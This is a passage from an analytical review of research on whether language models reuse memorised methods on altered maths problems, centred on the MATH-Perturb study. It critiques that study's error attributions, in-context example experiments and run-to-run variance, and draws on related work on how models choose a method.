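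Zhao and colleagues also compared which problems different models solved in the original form but failed in reverse. Models from the same family, such as two sizes of Qwen, tended to fail the same ones. Zhao and colleagues argue that difficulty alone would not produce this pattern, and suggest shared training data as one possible cause. But related models also tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses, which could produce the same pattern without any memorised answers.

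### Reading the faulty solutions

A model's working can show that it reused the original problem's method even when its final answer differs from the original one. Huang and colleagues focused on hard variants that a model failed after solving an easier version, so that they could compare the wrong solution with a right one. Many of the errors, especially in weaker models, were ordinary calculation slips, missed cases or gaps in knowledge. In other responses, the model relied on a condition that the annotators had changed, or used the original technique without checking that it still applied. Some responses answered the original question instead of the new one.

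Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by each model and attributed 8 of o1-mini's (40%) and 5 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorisation. They give no margins of error. Rough 95% ranges, calculated for this report from the published percentages using Wilson intervals, a standard method for small samples, are 22% to 61% for o1-mini and 11% to 47% for Claude. If both models had the same true rate, a difference of at least three cases would occur about half the time, so the samples do not show that o1-mini is more prone to these errors.

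Claude may have made more of them in absolute terms. It had 115 failures of the kind Huang and colleagues sampled from, and o1-mini had 56, so the two percentages correspond to about 29 hard variants for Claude and 22 for o1-mini.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much of the accuracy drop comes from memorisation. o1-mini solved 46 fewer hard variants than simple ones. If it would otherwise have solved all 22 affected variants, memorisation accounts for about half of the drop. Given the range for the 40% figure, the share could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. No other result in MATH-Perturb comes as close to separating the effect of memorised methods from that of greater difficulty, but the estimate depends on the accuracy of the judgements behind it.

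Those judgements are difficult to assess. Huang and colleagues do not say who read the solutions, how they picked the 20 cases, what rule they used to decide that an error came from memorisation, or whether a second reader agreed. OpenAI also hid o1-mini's full reasoning, so a reader could see only the solution it wrote at the end.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows why a rule for tracing errors to the original problem matters. Claude correctly noted that the first and second presenters must be neighbours, as must the second and third. It concluded that all three must sit in a row, and answered 1/12. This conclusion is true but leaves out the requirement that the second presenter sits in the middle. Huang and colleagues treat the error as a return to the original problem, but a student who had never seen the original could make the same mistake, because "three in a row" is a natural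 way to simplify the condition.

One workable rule would be to count an error as memorisation only if the response uses a step from the published solution at the point where the edit made that step invalid. Two people could then apply the rule independently. As a control, they could also read wrong solutions by people who had seen only the variant, without knowing which solutions came from people and which from the model. If they found the old method as often in the human solutions as in the model's, the model's errors would not be evidence of memorisation.

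### Twenty attempts at the same problem

Huang and colleagues ran two of their examples 20 times each.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, round table | o1-mini, rounding equation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 15 |
| Errors attributed to the original problem | 3 | 5 |
| Other errors | 7 | 0 |

Claude solved the round-table variant half the time, and it could not have reached the correct answer, 1/36, that often by guessing. It therefore had the knowledge the problem requires but did not use it reliably. The variant was also difficult for Claude in the ordinary sense, since seven of its ten errors had nothing to do with the original problem. On a single attempt, it had about a 15% chance of making the error that Huang and colleagues call memorisation. Method memorisation is therefore better understood as an error that occurs with some probability on each attempt than as a fixed list of problems that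 a model gets wrong.

All five of o1-mini's errors were the same. It correctly found that 10 and 13 both solve the equation, but gave both numbers when only the smallest was required. The original problem required all integer values, so Huang and colleagues conclude that o1-mini had memorised that requirement.

o1-mini had found a method that works for the new equation, so this is not method memorisation in the usual sense. It might have overlooked one word, or taken the word for a mistake, as a model might with the cars that drive apart. One could test this by asking for the smaller solution of an unfamiliar equation that has two. If o1-mini again listed both in a quarter of its attempts, the error could be explained without the original problem.

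The two problems were chosen as illustrations, so the results do not show how common such errors are. Making 20 attempts at each of the 279 hard variants would show this and separate the variants a model always fails from those it fails only occasionally.

### Putting the original solution in the prompt

To test directly how an old solution affects a model's answers, Huang and colleagues gave each model the original problem and its solution as an in-context example, followed by one of the variants. For 15 of the 18 models, they also ran a control with a random problem and solution from the same subject. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

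| Model | Simple: no example | Simple: random | Simple: original | Hard: no example | Hard: random | Hard: original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4 | 62.4 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 40.9 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 63.1 | 77.1 | 39.4 | 37.3 | 43.0 |
| o1-mini | 95.0 | 92.8 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 51.6 | 55.2 | 57.0 | 27.2 | 26.2 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.5 | 28.3 | 36.6 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 10.8 |

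Showing Claude the original solution raised its score on the simple variants by almost 25 points, while a random example raised it by only 4, so Claude clearly used the method it had been shown. On the hard variants the gain was smaller, at almost 11 points. Even when the original solution no longer works, it can contain useful facts, and part of it may still apply.

When models were given the original solution as an example, the gap between simple and hard variants widened for 17 of the 18 models and stayed the same for o1-mini. We would expect this if models follow the solution they are given. But the wider gap does not mean that the solution did harm, since twelve models scored higher on the hard variants with it than without an example, three scored the same and three scored lower.

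On the hard variants, 14 of the 15 models did better with the original solution as an example than with a random one, which suggests that the original helped them more than it misled them. The exception, MetaMath-13B, solved 10 variants with the original and 15 with a random example. Any example can hurt a small model's performance, though. NuminaMath-7B's score on simple variants fell from 40.1% to 24.7% with a random example, and memorised methods are unlikely to explain that drop.

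A score can stay the same when some answers improve and others get worse, so Huang and colleagues also compared the results on each hard variant with and without the original solution. An answer is "corrected" if it was wrong without the solution and right with it, and "spoiled" if the reverse happened.

| Model | Right without example | Corrected | Spoiled | Spoiled, as share of errors with example | Spoiled, as share of answers right before |
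|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 108 | 57 | 27 | 19% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 110 | 41 | 31 | 19% | 28% |
| o1-mini | 219 | 24 | 24 | 40% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 218 | 20 | 17 | 29% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 76 | 31 | 32 | 16% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28 | 20 | 18 | 7% | 64% |

Huang and colleagues describe the spoiled answers as a misleading effect and report that it is stronger in large models. They base this on spoiled answers as a share of a model's total errors, which is always small for weak models because they make so many errors. The last column, a new calculation, shows the share of its previously correct answers that each model lost. The order is reversed on this measure, with Llama losing nearly two thirds of its correct answers and o1-mini about a tenth.

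*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) looked for a similar effect in GPT-4o and two Llama models. In psychology, a mental set is the habit of sticking to a method that has worked before. In-context examples improved the models' scores but did not affect the number of steps in their solutions. The number of steps is weak evidence of whether the models copied the method in the examples, because different methods can take the same number of steps.

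### How many answers would change anyway?

Some of the corrected and spoiled answers would probably have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. Huang and colleagues do not report how many of the 279 results change when the same prompt is run again, and they give only overall success rates for their repeated sampling from three models.

A plain rerun should correct about as many answers as it spoils, and several models showed this pattern when given the example. o1-mini had 24 of each, NuminaMath-7B had 23 and Phi-3.5-mini had 17. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 57 answers and spoiled 27. If the example had no effect, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The original solution therefore helped Claude, but there is no comparable evidence that it misled o1-mini.

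Other researchers have measured how much results change between runs. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), four models answered 6,596 versions of GSM8K questions twice with greedy decoding and identical settings. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed, about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), sending a model the same requests in a different order changed 1.3% to 1.6% of the results on GSM8K but about 6% on MATH-500.

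At a baseline rate of 6%, about 17 of the 279 results on the hard variants would change, compared with the 48 that changed for o1-mini and the 84 for Claude. But 6% is probably too low for these models, because the hard variants are more difficult than most MATH-500 problems and more of them will be close to the limit of what a model can do. o1-mini's answers also vary a good deal between attempts, as the rounding equation shows. In the most extreme case, where o1-mini had the same 78.5% chance of solving every variant, a plain rerun would change about 94 results, so its 48 changes are well within what chance could produce.

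Average scores are much more stable than individual results. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash three times on 87 advanced problems and an altered version of each. Individual answers varied between runs, but accuracy fell by 26.4, 21.8 and 19.5 points on the altered versions, a statistically significant drop each time. Chance could therefore seriously distort the counts of corrected and spoiled answers, but it is much less likely to explain a large drop in accuracy.

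In the abstract of MATH-Perturb, Huang and colleagues write that in-context examples taken from the original problems amplify the blind use of learned methods. That may be true, but showing it would take two more pieces of evidence. One is a rerun without the examples, ideally with several attempts at each problem. Zhao and colleagues similarly use the majority outcome of ten answers to decide whether a model solved a problem. The other is a reading of the answers that became wrong when the examples were added. If most of Claude's 27 followed the solution in the prompt past the point where it stopped working, that would be strong evidence that the examples misled the model.

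### How a model settles on a method

None of this explains why a model would choose the wrong method when it can also carry out the right one. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the cause is the training data. Worked solutions show the method that succeeded but seldom include the reason for choosing it. A model trained on them has to learn to choose a method using whatever clues it can find, some of which may be irrelevant.

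Nguyen and colleagues tested this with lists of definitions such as n = 10 and m = n + 12. The definitions form two chains, only one of which leads to the variable in the question. They trained two small models on solutions that start with the correct chain, then shuffled the order of the definitions. The mathematics stayed the same, but the models could switch to the other chain. By the end of training, the models were highly confident in their choice of chain, whether it was right or wrong. When each training solution instead began with a sentence explaining the choice, one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, solved 93% of the problems on a single attempt and nearly all of them within eight.

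The same researchers found a similar weakness in small reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of larger ones. When they made the models start their reasoning with "Okay", the working tended to be long, with a lot of checking, while "To" produced a short, direct solution. The choice of first word changed accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by up to 20% and length by a factor of up to 5.8. Longer reasoning did not always give better answers. One model named Athens as the capital of Greece when its reasoning began with "The", but reasoned its way to Thessaloniki after "Okay".

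One of their examples also shows the limits of matching answers. They asked an 8-billion-parameter model to add 66 and 50 in base 7, where the answer is 146. By default, the model answered 116, the sum in base 10. A count of matching answers would treat this as a return to ordinary arithmetic, yet the model's working correctly gave 6 as the last digit and 4 as the next before ending with the wrong total. When the reasoning began with "Okay", the model got 146.

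These results make it more plausible that superficial features of a problem could trigger an old method, but they do not show that they do. The irrelevant cues were the order of the definitions and the first word of the model's own reasoning, rather than the wording of a familiar contest problem. The models were also small, and they chose between two chains or between short and long working, rather than between two mathematical methods.

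Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) studied mathematical methods more directly in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*. They had eight open models solve 3,800 problems and recorded the activity inside each model as it processed its own solution. A program then sorted solutions with similar activity into 225 groups across all the models and sources of problems, without information about the topic or whether the answer was correct.

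Two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, judged whether the five most typical solutions in each group shared a specific approach. Claude Opus 4.7 found one in 82% of the groups and GPT-5.4 in 77%, compared with 6% and 11% of control groups made up of solutions from other groups. The reading of o1-mini's errors had no such control. No single subject dominated any of the 40 groups from the MATH dataset. One group contained precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory problems whose solutions all turned the conditions into equations and eliminated variables.

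Goudarzi and colleagues then asked the models to solve the same problem using different approaches. Depending on the model, at least two of the solutions were in different groups for 60% to 96% of problems. When the researchers only reworded the problem, the solution stayed in the same group 70% to 84% of the time for seven of the eight models.

The two percentages measure different things, so the contrast between them is less sharp than it looks. Rewording moved Qwen2.5-14B's solutions to a new group 22% of the time. If asking for a different approach had no more effect than rewording, two solutions to a problem would still fall in different groups about 35% of the time, and with three solutions the figure would be around 50%. The actual figure for this model was 60%. The requested approach probably matters, but part of the movement is noise.

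If the finding holds, it fits the idea that models have methods they can reuse across topics. It does not show how a model picks a method or whether it checks that the method fits, since none of the problems was a hard perturbation. MATH-Perturb would allow a more direct test, in which a researcher records a model's internal activity on an original problem and then on many attempts at its hard variant. If the model was reusing the old method, its wrong solutions should resemble the original solution more closely than its right ones do. This test would need much finer groups. With only five groups for all the MATH problems, a solution that separates even and odd numbers would probably fall into the same group as one that separates remainders on division by 3.
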